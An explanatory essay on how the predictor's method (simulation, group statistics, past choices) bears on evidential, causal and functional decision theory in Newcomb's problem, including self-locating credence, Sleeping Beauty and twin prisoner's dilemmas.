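# How the method of prediction affects the rational choice in Newcomb's problem

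## What is Newcomb's problem, and how could someone's choice be predicted?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how people should choose when they are unsure what will result. A person faces two boxes: a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and she keeps the money inside. Some time earlier, a predictor examined her and predicted her choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected her to one-box, and left that box empty if it expected her to two-box. She knows these rules and has good reason to think the predictor will be right about her.

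The payoffs are as follows, where M is the prize that may be in the opaque box and K is the sure sum in the transparent one.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| She takes one box | M = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | M + K = $1,001,000 | K = $1,000 |

The physicist William Newcomb, of the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969 in his essay "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". Nozick returned to it in 1974 and 1993, according to *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008). He was troubled that two seemingly sound arguments lead to opposite choices.

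*Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox* (Craig, 1987) recounts Nozick's arguments for both choices. To see the case for one-boxing, suppose that everyone who took only the opaque box got the million, and everyone who took both got only $1,000. A bystander could rationally give high odds that the next two-boxer will get only $1,000, and if the payout came later, the two-boxer herself ought to offer the same bet. The case for two-boxing is that the million is already either in the opaque box or not. Suppose that box has a glass side facing a well-wisher. Whatever he sees inside, he hopes she will take both boxes, and she knows this.

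Nozick wrote almost nothing about the predictor's method in the founding paper. His being might come from another planet with an advanced science. It has often predicted the chooser's decisions correctly and, as far as she knows, never incorrectly, and it has also been right about many people like her. Nozick did stipulate that the being leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that she will randomise, for instance by tossing a coin, and he set aside influence that runs backwards in time. But in one passage, which Craig quotes, he makes the right choice depend on the method. He writes that if she believes the predictor looks into the future and in some sense sees what she is doing, "there is no problem", and she should take only the opaque box.

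### Three theories of rational choice

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells a person to choose the act that has the highest expected value conditional on her performing it, given everything else she knows. Write a for an act, s for a possible state of the world (here, opaque box full or empty), B for her background knowledge and u(a, s) for what she gets if she does a in state s. EDT ranks acts by

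V(a) = Σ P(s | a and B) × u(a, s),

where the sum runs over the states. The act stands to the right of the bar, so it counts as a piece of news. If one-boxing would be a sign that the box is full, that sign raises the value of one-boxing.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells her to choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. When her act has no influence on which state obtains, as in Newcomb's problem, the formula becomes

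U(a) = Σ P(s | B) × u(a, s).

She weighs each state by how likely she thinks it is, and she uses the same probabilities whichever act she is considering.

The statistician Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, describes the contrast in terms of a population. EDT maximises the average result among the people who in fact take action *a*. CDT maximises the average result if an outside intervention made everyone take action *a*. The two averages differ whenever the people who take the action differ beforehand from those who don't. In both theories, the averages come from the agent's own model of the world, which may be wrong.

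Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both. Under FDT, she should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure wherever anything runs or represents that procedure. FDT relies on what its proponents call subjunctive dependence between the prediction and her choice, meaning that the prediction would have been different if her decision procedure had produced a different output. This dependence need not be causal. For example, two calculators of the same design show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other, and under FDT she should think of her choice as she would think of the answer they both give. Critics dispute when subjunctive dependence holds.

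### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let R1 be the share of one-boxers whom the predictor gets right, and R2 the share of two-boxers whom it gets right. Suppose for now that the chooser knows nothing that would make these shares a poor guide to her own case. If she takes one box, the box is full with probability R1, so

V(one box) = R1 × M.

If she takes both, she has K for certain, and she also gets the million in case the predictor has made a mistake about her, which has probability 1 − R2. So

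V(both boxes) = K + (1 − R2) × M.

EDT recommends one-boxing when its expected payoff exceeds that of two-boxing. Moving the terms in M to one side gives (R1 + R2 − 1) × M > K, and hence R1 + R2 > 1 + K/M. With the usual sums of $1,000,000 for M and $1,000 for K, the threshold is 1.001. If the predictor is equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers, so that R1 = R2 = R, then R must exceed 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin toss. At R = 0.9, the expected payoff is $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing.

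R1 + R2 − 1 is the probability that the box is full given that she takes one box, minus the probability that it is full given that she takes both. EDT recommends taking one box only if this difference is larger than K/M, which is one in a thousand. Overall accuracy can mislead, because it can be high even when the difference is zero. Suppose 95 per cent of people take both boxes, and a predictor always forecasts two-boxing. It is right 95 per cent of the time, but R1 is 0 and R2 is 1, so the difference is zero and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

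Nozick thought that nobody would feel torn unless accuracy were far higher than this. He presumed that we would all take both boxes if the chance of a correct prediction were only 0.6. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the statistician Neal (2026) disagrees, believing that many people would still take one. Leslie (1991) describes a similar split between people who would take both given the slightest chance of a wrong prediction and people who would take one even if the predictor had been wrong fifteen per cent of the time. Whatever people would actually do, EDT recommends taking one box at any accuracy above the threshold.

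For CDT the accuracy makes no difference at all. Let p be the chooser's probability that the opaque box is full. Then

U(one box) = p × M, and U(both boxes) = p × M + K.

The difference is K for every value of p. Two-boxing dominates, which means it does better in every possible state. Here it yields $1,000 more whether the box is full or empty. R may help her estimate p, but it isn't part of the comparison, and no estimate of p can reverse the ranking.

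After Scientific American published the puzzle, many readers who wrote to the magazine (1974) objected that dominance reasoning assumes the states are probabilistically independent of the acts, and in this problem they are not. Nozick had already answered this objection in his 1969 essay with a story, which Craig sets out with its numbers. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them carried a fatal hereditary disease that also makes people intellectually inclined. The son is deciding between graduate school and baseball, and slightly prefers the academic life. He values graduate school at −20 if he has the disease and 100 if not, and baseball at −25 and 95. Choosing graduate school is evidence of the disease, so the states are not independent of his act. Nozick calls it "perfectly wild" to choose baseball for that reason, because the son's genes are already fixed.

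The story does show that dominance reasoning can still hold when act and state are merely correlated. It is weaker as an argument against EDT. Nozick conceded in a note that the son's preference for academic life should be as strong a sign of the disease as his choice. If so, the preference screens off the act, meaning that a son who knows his preference learns nothing more about his health by acting on it, and EDT also recommends graduate school. Whether something similar happens in Newcomb's problem depends on what the predictor looked at and how much of that the chooser knows.

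Craig reports both sides of a further dispute, about how to interpret "if" when we ask what would happen if she chose otherwise. The philosopher David Lewis held that we should keep the past as it was, in which case she would end up $1,000 poorer by taking one box than by taking both. Terence Horgan replied that in this problem we should keep the predictor's accuracy and let the past vary a little, since she is nearly certain that the predictor is right about her. On his reading, it is false that taking one box would leave her $1,000 poorer. Both readings have drawbacks, since Lewis has her reason about a case in which a predictor she trusts has made a mistake, and Horgan has her reason as though the contents of a sealed box varied with her choice.

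### Three ways to predict a choice

A predictor might *simulate* the chooser. To find out what someone's pocket calculator will show, one can key the same sum into another calculator of the same model. A predictor that could copy her way of reasoning would present the copy with the two boxes and see what it did. In a causal diagram, where arrows run from causes to effects, one source feeds two lines:

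her decision procedure → the copy's choice → the prediction → the contents of the box

her decision procedure → her own choice

A run of her own reasoning thus lies upstream of the prediction. Her present deliberation is another run, and it comes later.

Or a predictor might go by the *group she belongs to*. A motor insurer charges an eighteen-year-old more because drivers of that age have more accidents, and it does so without having seen this one drive. A predictor could likewise note that most people of her education and age take both boxes. The diagram has a shared background trait behind both the choice and the prediction:

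background trait → the prediction → the contents of the box

background trait → her own choice

This has the same structure as the smoking lesion, a standard case in decision theory that Sjölander uses as his running example. In that case, a genetic lesion makes people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer, so smokers get cancer more often even if smoking does no harm. Statisticians call this confounding. The trait that the predictor observes need not be the one that influences the choice. Neal gives the example of height, which has little effect on how anyone reasons about boxes. But people under 180 cm are more likely to be women, and being a woman might affect the choice. If it does, sex is a common cause of both height and the choice.

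A predictor might also *extrapolate from her own past choices*, as a barista does who starts on a regular customer's usual order when she comes through the door. Here the prediction draws on things she herself did:

her lasting habits and character → her earlier choices → the prediction → the contents of the box

her lasting habits and character → her own choice now

An extra arrow may run from the earlier choices to the present one, since people form habits by repetition. If she will play again, her present choice also becomes an input to the next prediction. Neal rules that out in his statement of the problem, where she cares only about the money from a single round.

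A predictor of this kind extrapolates from her record of choices, which is easy to confuse with the predictor's record of success, meaning its past hits and misses. The predictor uses the first as evidence about her, and she uses the second as evidence about the predictor when she estimates R1 and R2. A predictor can have or use one record without the other. For example, a shop may hold ten years of her purchases without ever having tried to forecast one. Nozick's being has an excellent record of success, including with some of her own choices, but nobody has said whether it ever used those choices to make its next forecast.

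None of the diagrams has an arrow from the chooser's present choice to the prediction. CDT therefore gives the same recommendation whether the prediction is based on a questionnaire, a brain scan or her bank statements. The method can matter to CDT only if it adds a causal path from her choice to the contents of the box. Simulation may do so indirectly, if she cannot tell whether she is the person or the copy.

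The method of prediction can affect what EDT recommends through what the agent knows about it. The threshold calculation used R1 and R2, which are frequencies in a population, in place of her own conditional probabilities. Neal states the assumption this requires, which is that given either act, nothing else she knows changes her probability that the predictor got her right. Knowing the method can make that assumption false. If she learns which group the predictor put her in, and that it predicts two-boxing for everyone in that group, she can infer that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice then gives her no further evidence about what the box contains, so EDT joins CDT in recommending both boxes. If the same predictor had used the same method without her knowing, EDT could have recommended taking one.

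Under FDT, the rational choice depends on whether the prediction depends on her decision procedure. A prediction made with a faithful copy of her reasoning most clearly meets that condition. A prediction based on her height and birthplace seems not to, since it would have been the same whatever her procedure's output. A prediction based on her past choices is harder to classify, because she may have made those choices using a different procedure, or the same procedure applied to a different question. The rational choice under FDT could therefore differ among these three predictors even if each had an accuracy of 0.9.

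### Could there be such a predictor?

Some philosophers doubt that any method of prediction would give the problem its intended form. In *Newcomb's Paradox and the Direction of Causation*, Mackie (1977) calls the predictor the seer and cuts the prize from $1,000,000 to $10,000, which raises the EDT threshold for R from 0.5005 to 0.55. He then goes through the ways the seer could have succeeded.

In some of them, the player's choice affects the money. The seer might always fill the box, then empty it through a hidden trapdoor if the player reaches for both. Causation might run backwards from the choice to the prediction. Or the game might have many rounds, with the seer learning from each. Taking one box is clearly sensible in all these cases, and no puzzle remains. Craig disputes that backward causation is involved when the seer is an all-knowing God. He argues that God's belief about the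 player's choice depends on the choice as a true statement depends on the fact it states, which is not a relation of cause and effect. He still concludes that the player should take one box.

Under some other mechanisms, the player has nothing to deliberate about. A hypnotist may have made her choose as he foresaw, or her character may already determine her choice, which a seer with a perfect grasp of psychology can predict. Mackie calls the question of what she should do "idle" if her earlier character determines what she will do. But if she can shape her character before an infallible seer examines her, she should make herself a one-boxer. If she can fool the seer, she should pass for a one-boxer and then take both boxes. She should also take both if the seer has merely been lucky or relies on a psychological theory that some people manage to defeat.

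Mackie concludes that "no conceivable kind of situation" satisfies the whole natural specification, which requires that the seer's success is no accident, the player is still free to decide, and the choice has no influence on what is in the box. Each mechanism he lists meets some of these conditions by violating another.

Neal answers that the predictor does not need near-perfect accuracy. EDT and CDT disagree once R passes 0.5005, so a moderately good predictor is enough, and he thinks ordinary statistics could supply one. Groups of people differ on average in almost everything, from how much they like popcorn to how well they play backgammon, and it would be a coincidence if they did not differ in how often they take one box or both. In an example with invented frequencies, sorting people into just two categories gives an accuracy of 0.77 for both one-boxers and two-boxers.

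To obtain real frequencies, the organisers would first have to deceive a group of subjects into believing that the predictor had a proven record, then observe their choices, because what people say they would do in a hypothetical game is a poor guide. Neal considers this an ordinary kind of difficulty. He grants that the stated accuracy might never match the actual accuracy. For example, people told that the accuracy is 0.7 might behave so that it is only 0.65, people told 0.65 might lower it to 0.6, and so on. He thinks this unlikely, but nobody has run the experiment.

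The reply counts against the claim that no situation could make the theories conflict. It is a weaker defence of Nozick's almost infallible being, and here Neal nearly agrees with Mackie, since he argues that only a simulation of the chooser's thoughts could be so accurate and that this may be beyond any possible technology. Moderate accuracy also raises a problem. If a predictor is right about 99.99 per cent of people, the chooser can hardly suppose that she is an exception. At 90 per cent, she may well suspect that something unusual about her puts her among the people it gets wrong, and whether that suspicion is reasonable depends on how the predictor makes its predictions.

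## What should you choose if the predictor simulates you?

If the predictor simulates you, you have little reason to suspect that you are an exception, because it works from your own reasoning rather than an average over other people. The simulation may also give you a reason for one-boxing that CDT can accept. For all you know, you are the simulation, which chooses before the predictor decides whether to fill the box, so your choice could affect what goes in it.

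*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, lays out the events in order. In outline:

1. The predictor scans the person and starts a simulation of her.
2. The simulation sees two boxes and hears that the predictor has already made its prediction, which is not yet true.
3. The simulation chooses, and the predictor adopts that choice as its prediction about the real person.
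4. The predictor puts the million in the real opaque box or leaves the box empty.
5. The real person sees two boxes, hears the same words and makes her choice.

If the simulation is faithful, whatever the chooser sees and thinks at step 5 also occurred at step 2, so she cannot tell which step she is at. At step 5, taking both boxes gains her $1,000 and changes nothing else. At step 2, the boxes in front of her are simulated, but her choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. This effect comes after its cause, so CDT counts it.

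One reader of the post objected that a theory in which choices affect earlier predictions should no longer be called CDT. Neal replied that this involves no backward causation, since the chooser may be acting before the predictor decides. He compared her to someone who knows from family lore that she descends from a famous person, but not whether she is a grandchild or a great-grandchild. People often have to act without knowing exactly where they are in a sequence of events, and CDT can handle that uncertainty.

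The idea predates the post, since the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published it on his blog in November 2005, in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*. He defines "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behaviour, so a perfect simulation of you is you, just as a perfect simulation of multiplication is multiplication. On that definition, a reliable predictor must contain a second copy of the chooser. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, says he wrote up the idea about twenty years earlier, in a paper that the journal *Mind* rejected. He argues that to predict so well, the predictor would have to measure a person's brain and simulate her thoughts. If functionalism is true, meaning that anything that performs the right mental functions has a mind, the simulation would be a conscious being.

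### How likely must it be that she is the simulation?

Neal gave the argument in a paragraph in 2006. He worked it out in full in a 2026 paper, assuming that the simulated person wants the real person to do well. The table shows what the real person receives.

| | She takes one box | She takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| She is real, and the simulation took one box | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| She is real, and the simulation took both | $0 | $1,000 |
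| She is the simulation, and the real person will take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She is the simulation, and the real person will take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing no longer dominates. It is better by K in the two rows where she is real and worse by M in the two rows where she is the simulation, so CDT has to weigh the rows by their probabilities. Let s be her self-locating credence that she is the simulation, that is, how strongly she believes she is the simulated one of two copies that cannot tell themselves apart. Then

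U(one box) − U(both boxes) = s × M − (1 − s) × K.

This is positive when s > K/(M + K). With the usual sums, the threshold is 1,000/1,001,000, or just under 0.001. A chooser who thinks she has a 1% chance of being the simulation should take one box, because doing so is worth $9,010 more to her than taking both. With s = 0.5, the value Neal uses, the advantage is $499,500. More than one simulation would raise s further. *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, another forum post, gives s = 2/3 for a predictor that runs two simulations.

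The formula doesn't include the predictor's accuracy, R, or her opinion about what the other copy does. EDT also recommends one box, but the advantage of doing so under EDT is $999,000 × R, which is about twice as large when R is close to one. Neal's explanation is that two copies are making this decision. Under CDT, each copy counts only the effect of its own choice, $499,500, and twice that is $999,000. Under EDT, her choice is also evidence about the other copy's choice, so she counts both effects.

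FDT makes the same recommendation even if she has no doubt about who she is, because both runs share her decision procedure. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, contrast this with the simulation argument, in which she can influence either the prediction or the real person's choice, depending on which copy she is, but never both. Under theories like FDT, she determines both. Since all three theories can recommend one box when the predictor simulates her, the case does not help to choose among them, as Neal says of EDT and CDT.

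### A predictor that simulates only some of the time

Cooper and colleagues also consider a predictor that is right 75 per cent of the time. It tosses a fair coin. On heads, it fills the opaque box with probability ½. On tails, it simulates the chooser and fills the box only if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer then finds the million with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × 1 = 0.75, and a two-boxer with probability 0.25. Judged in advance, a policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and a policy of taking both $251,000.

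If the coin landed heads, she is certainly the real person. If it landed tails, there are two copies and she could be either. Choosing a value for s here has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty, a well-known puzzle about probability. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day with a drug, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

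David Lewis answered ½ (halving), reasoning that Beauty knew all along that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. Adam Elga answered ⅓ (thirding), because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Halving and thirding give the following credences for the coin-tossing predictor.

| | Heads, and she is real | Tails, and she is real | Tails, and she is the simulation (s) | Advantage of one box under CDT |
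|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | ½ | ¼ | ¼ | $249,250 |
| Thirding | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | about $332,667 |

Both values of s are hundreds of times the threshold, so halvers and thirders agree that she should take one box.

Halvers and thirders choose differently only if the predictor almost never runs a simulation. Let t be the probability that it does, and suppose that otherwise it fills the box at random as before. Judged in advance, a policy of taking one box yields t × M − K more on average than a policy of taking both, so it is better whenever t exceeds K/M, or 0.001. A thirder has s = t/(1 + t). Putting this into the condition s > K/(M + K) gives t > K/M again, so she takes one box exactly when that policy is better in advance. A halver has s = t/2 and takes one box only if t exceeds 2K/(M + K), which is almost 0.002. If t is between these two thresholds, the halver takes both boxes, although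 a policy of taking one would have been better on average.

Cooper and colleagues explain the match with thirding by building on a 1997 result of Piccione and Rubinstein. When the world depends on an agent only through exact copies of her, an agent who combines CDT with thirding can always endorse the ex ante optimal policy, the one she would have chosen before the problem arose.

A thirder also needs reasons that do not depend on the payoffs, and Neal's 2006 paper gives several. If Beauty gives heads a probability of ½ on waking and then learns that it is Monday, she must, by the rules of probability, raise it to ⅔. Neal finds this ridiculous for a fair coin that has not yet affected her. Similarly, a halver who learns that she is the real person must assign a probability of ⅔ to the possibility that the predictor ran no simulation.

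Neal also gives an example without memory loss. A sailor tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. If it lands tails, he has two, with women in two different ports. If it lands heads, he has one, with whichever woman's city comes first in a guidebook. A child of his who has never seen the guidebook should think heads half as likely as tails, because the child had only an even chance of being born if the coin landed heads. Halvers can reply that the real chooser, unlike the sailor's child, was going to exist either way. The dispute hardly affects the choice between one box and two unless t is tiny.

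### What the argument takes for granted

Someone who rejects functionalism may think that a computer simulation of a person would be a zombie, which behaves like a person but experiences nothing. The chooser knows that she has experiences, so she would know that she is not the simulation. Then s would be zero, and CDT would recommend taking both boxes. Neal accepts this consequence and thinks she should treat a zombie's prediction like one based on group statistics.

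Doubting functionalism is not enough to escape the argument, though. Suppose she thinks the simulation is conscious with probability f. A thirder then has s = f/(1 + f) and should take one box if f is above one in a thousand, while a halver should do so if f is above about two in a thousand. To justify taking both boxes on this ground, she has to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that the simulation has no experiences. The predictor also might not use a computer. Neal quotes a 1979 passage in which Lewis imagines predicting a man's choice with a flesh-and-blood replica, copied atom for atom. It is much harder to deny that such a replica has experiences, but Lewis did not ask how the man could know that he wasn't the replica himself.

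The assumption that the simulation cares what the real person earns is weaker. The simulation presumably stops existing soon after it chooses, and will never spend the money. If it doesn't care about the real person, the chooser's decision matters to her only if she is real. She should therefore decide as though she were, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* admits that the argument may fail here. Aaronson stipulates that the chooser wants to maximise the real person's earnings. Neal argues that indifference would be bizarre, and perhaps incoherent, because the simulation has nearly the same thoughts as the real person and is never sure that it isn't her. Anyone who cares only about "me", and not about people who closely resemble her, should also stop caring about her future self, who is a slightly different person.

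That comparison is imperfect. A woman's future self will remember her and carry out her plans, but the real person gets nothing from the simulation except the contents of a box. In Neal's statement of the standard problem, participants also have no interest in what any other participant receives. If the simulation counts as another person, its sympathy is therefore an addition to the problem, though a small one. With s = 0.5, the simulation need only value a dollar for the real person more than a thousandth as much as the real person does. Neal's 2006 paper also gives a version that doesn't depend on sympathy, in which the chooser always meant to give the money to charity, so the simulation and the real person want the same thing.

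She cannot find out whether she is the real person by pinching herself because, as Aaronson says, the simulation pinches itself too and feels the same. Suppose instead that the predictor announces that the simulation is over and that she is the person it was modelling. If she can be certain of this, s is zero and CDT again recommends taking both boxes. But if the simulation heard the same announcement, hearing it gives her no evidence that she is real. If only the real person hears it, the simulation faced a different situation, and its choice is a less reliable guide to hers. The predictor would be wrong about someone who takes one box when unsure whether she is real and both boxes when sure. An honest predictor cannot tell a conscious simulation that it is real, so it cannot include the announcement in such a simulation. If it still reliably predicts the choices of people who have heard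 the announcement, it must use some other method, and the argument of this section does not apply to it.

The same uncertainty weakens Nozick's argument from the well-wisher who can see into the opaque box. Neal points out that if the chooser is the simulation, there may be no well-wisher. If there is one, and he understands the situation, he will tell her to take only the opaque box.

She may also doubt more than the argument requires. Neal's conditions for a Newcomb problem require participants to be confident of the set-up, including that the boxes were filled before they chose. A chooser who may be a simulation lacks that confidence. Neal allows that a strict reader could disqualify the case for this reason, but he thinks no Newcomb problem with near-perfect prediction would then be possible. He also sets aside the worry that, if a computer can produce her experience of the game, there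 may be no real person and no money at all, though he expects this would be a major concern in reality.

### Several unreliable simulations

A predictor that cannot copy the chooser exactly might run several simulations, each with some randomness, and predict the most common choice. Neal shows that the chooser may then do best by making her choice very slightly random.

He takes three simulations. Suppose that every copy, the real one included, takes one box with probability p, using a coin toss or some such device. The predictor fills the box if at least two simulations take one box, which has probability

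q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

The real person's expected payoff is M × q + K × (1 − p). Setting its slope to zero gives 6M × p(1 − p) = K, and the solution with the highest payoff is p = 0.99983. At that value she expects $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than if every copy always took one box. The gain arises because a single simulation taking both boxes doesn't change the majority vote. If each copy takes both boxes about once in six thousand times, the real person will occasionally do so and gain an extra $1,000, but two of the three simulations will almost never do so together.

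The chooser reaches the same figure from the inside. She is the real person with probability ¼ and one of the simulations with probability ¾. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). So

U(one box) − U(both boxes) = ¾ × 2p(1 − p) × M − ¼ × K.

At p = 0.99983 this is zero, and she has no reason to regret whichever act her coin selects. Taking both boxes would look better to her if p were slightly higher, and taking one box would look better if it were slightly lower. Neal uses the eight cents mainly to make a theoretical point, that the copies are separate agents who can act differently rather than one person who must always make the same choice.

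The formula also has a less welcome result for defenders of CDT. At p = 0, it comes to −$250. If she expects all her copies to take both boxes, a single vote for one box cannot change the majority, so she should take both as well. Always taking both boxes is therefore what Cooper and colleagues call a ratifiable policy, meaning that an agent who expects to follow it has no causal reason to depart from it. Yet it leaves the real person with $1,000. Cooper and colleagues note that a problem may have several ratifiable policies, and they show that the best policy is among them, but not that a follower of CDT will settle on it. This difficulty does not arise with a single simulation, because her one vote always decides.

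Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who randomises would remove the eight cents. A predictor that only observes its simulations could come close to enforcing the rule by filling the box only if all three take one box. The probability of a full box is then q = p³, one simulation taking both boxes loses the million, and the best value of p is exactly 1. Neal sees no good reason for Nozick's rule and compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone whose deliberations involve logarithms. Aaronson instead lets the predictor fill the box with probability p, the same probability that the chooser takes one box. Her expected payoff is then M × p + K × (1 − p), which is also highest when p is 1. Randomising raises her expected payoff only if the predictor's procedure makes the probability of a full box greater than p, as a majority vote does when p is high.

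### Is simulation the only way to predict so well?

Neal claims that only simulation could give an accuracy such as 0.9999, because some people's thoughts vary a great deal while they deliberate. Their choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil lead breaks. To predict them this accurately, the predictor would have to simulate the room as well as the brain. If Neal is right, EDT loses much of its support. Many people are most inclined to one-box when the predictor is almost never wrong, and on his view those are the cases in which CDT also recommends it.

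Aaronson similarly argues that a predictor that never fails must be able to predict everything else about a chooser, because she could tie her choice to any memory. In his example, she recalls a summer camp, a counsellor and some hidden candy bars, counts the letters in their names, gets 27, and takes one box because the number is odd. He calls the prediction task "you-complete", by analogy with "complete" problems in computer science, which are as hard as any in their class.

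In the comments on Aaronson's post, a reader named Wolfgang observed that the predictor has to forecast only one choice, for which a small part of the brain might be enough. Another reader pointed out that people have limited powers of computation and cannot base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Aaronson then restated the requirement, saying that the predictor must be able to predict the choice and anything the choice might be sensitive to. That may be very little for someone who made up her mind years ago. Wolfgang added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether a person knew it and accepted it.

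These replies suggest that Neal's claim depends on how many people waver. Suppose a simple test is always right about people with settled views and right half the time about everyone else. Its accuracy is at least 0.9999 if no more than two people in ten thousand waver. Nobody knows the true proportion, but it is probably much higher among people who have just heard of the problem, so Neal's claim is plausible for them. The claim is less plausible for a predictor that examines only people who have defended one answer for years.

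Simulation may not be that accurate either. Quantum physics rules out copying the complete state of a brain without disturbing it, so a perfect simulation is impossible. Neal expects that for some people even a very good simulation would often choose differently from the original. He notes that a program running on a digital computer could be copied exactly, but sets that case aside as a different problem. Modest accuracy also doesn't prove that the predictor used a cruder method. In his 2006 paper, Neal imagines an excellent simulation followed by a careless assistant who sometimes fills the wrong box. If the assistant brings the accuracy down to 0.7, the simulation's choice still shifts the probability of a full box by 0.4, and CDT recommends taking one box as long as s is above about 0.0025.

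Neal argued in 2006 that his opponents should at least hint at how anyone could predict so accurately without simulation or backward causation. A test that works on people with settled views is such a hint. If it ever reached an accuracy of 0.9999 without modelling anyone's thoughts, a chooser who knew how it worked would have no reason to suspect that she was a simulation, and according to CDT she should take both boxes.

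## Can a prediction made without a simulation be treated as one?

The argument from self-location works only if the chooser might be a copy run by the predictor, and many predictors don't run one. Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that Newcomb's problem requires much less than the usual story suggests.

Lewis argued that several details of Newcomb's problem are inessential. The prediction need not come before the choice, so long as the choice has no effect on it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, because a machine could run a process whose outcome would justify one, and pay out the million or not depending on that outcome. Lewis called this a potentially predictive process. His main example was simulation by a replica of the chooser, which could be anything from an atom-for-atom duplicate to beads on an abacus. Even a poor replica would do if its accuracy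 exceeded 0.5005.

Lewis pointed out that the easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament. Suppose two prisoners in separate cells may each take $1,000, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if the other does not take the $1,000. A prisoner then gets $1,000,000 if neither takes the $1,000, $1,000 if both do, $1,001,000 if only that prisoner does, and nothing if only the other does.

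| | The other leaves the $1,000 | The other takes the $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves it | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes it | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting (here, taking the $1,000) whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The payoffs match those of Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner in place of the predictor. If the prisoners are twins who think alike, a case Lewis credits to Nozick, each one's choice is strong evidence about the other's.

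Lewis would still take the $1,000, however sure he was that the other prisoner would choose as he did, because his choice has no effect on the other prisoner's. Leslie used similar examples but reached the opposite conclusion. If an exact double in another half of the universe is certain to do whatever he does, he can get a bird killed there by throwing a stone here. He calls this "quasi-causing" and thinks it is just as good as true causation for getting things done. José Luis Bermúdez has challenged the claim that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same, and *There are replicas and replicas* (Céspedes, 2013) defends Lewis against him.

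If Lewis is right, a twin can replace a simulation in Newcomb's problem. That doesn't mean a twin can replace one in the self-locating argument, since a prisoner normally knows which of the two prisoners she is. Cooper and colleagues ask whether CDT can still recommend cooperation if she allows that she might be the other prisoner, or any other prediction of her choice.

### Describing a predictor by a function

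Let p be the probability that the agent takes one box, or cooperates. Her dependence function F(p) is the probability that the predictor expects one-boxing, or that her twin cooperates, given that policy. For a perfect simulation, F(p) = p. For the predictor that tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate her, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. In general, F(1) = R1 and F(0) = 1 − R2. The function describes how her expectations about the prediction vary with her policy, whatever connects the two.

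A finite number of simulations can reproduce some dependence functions exactly. In such a model, the predictor samples the agent's act N times, independently, and applies a fixed rule, which may involve chance, to the results. Cooper and colleagues show that, with two possible acts, an exact model exists if and only if F is constantly 0, constantly 1, or a polynomial whose value lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever p does.

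Some polynomials fail, such as F(p) = 4p(1 − p). Since F(0) = 0, the predictor must never predict one-boxing when every simulation takes both boxes. Since F(½) = 1, it must always predict one-boxing when p = ½. But all N simulations then take both boxes with probability (½)ᴺ, so it cannot meet both requirements, however many simulations it runs.

If F is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, simulations can at least approximate it. The predictor could run N simulations and apply F to the share that took one box. As N grows, the largest error shrinks to zero, and the best policies in the approximate problems approach the best policies in the real one. But being the limit of ratifiable policies under some series of approximations is only weak support for a policy, because approximations with many small wiggles can give a great many policies this property. The ex ante optimal policies have the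 advantage that ratifiable policies approach them under every such series.

If F is differentiable, the agent can model the prediction locally by imagining simulations that reproduce F's value and slope at the policy p she expects to follow. She may need a different set of simulations for a different policy. A local model is enough for CDT because an agent using CDT considers only whether she would gain by acting differently now, given the policy she expects to follow.

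With an exact or a local model, the agent applies thirding, which gives every expected copy equal weight, and then CDT. Cooper and colleagues prove that CDT allows exactly those policies from which the ex ante expected payoff does not slope upwards in either direction. The ex ante optimal policy always meets this condition, but so does a local maximum that is not the global one, and so does a local minimum where the slope is zero.

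### A twin who wakes twice

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the exact model with the twins Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming new memories. She wakes twice, and each time she decides whether to testify against her sister. Dorothea decides only once, and she benefits from Theodora's cooperation only if Theodora cooperates both times.

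| Dorothea's payoff | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

Dorothea thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Theodora resembles her but is less decisive. Even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora does so only five times in six.

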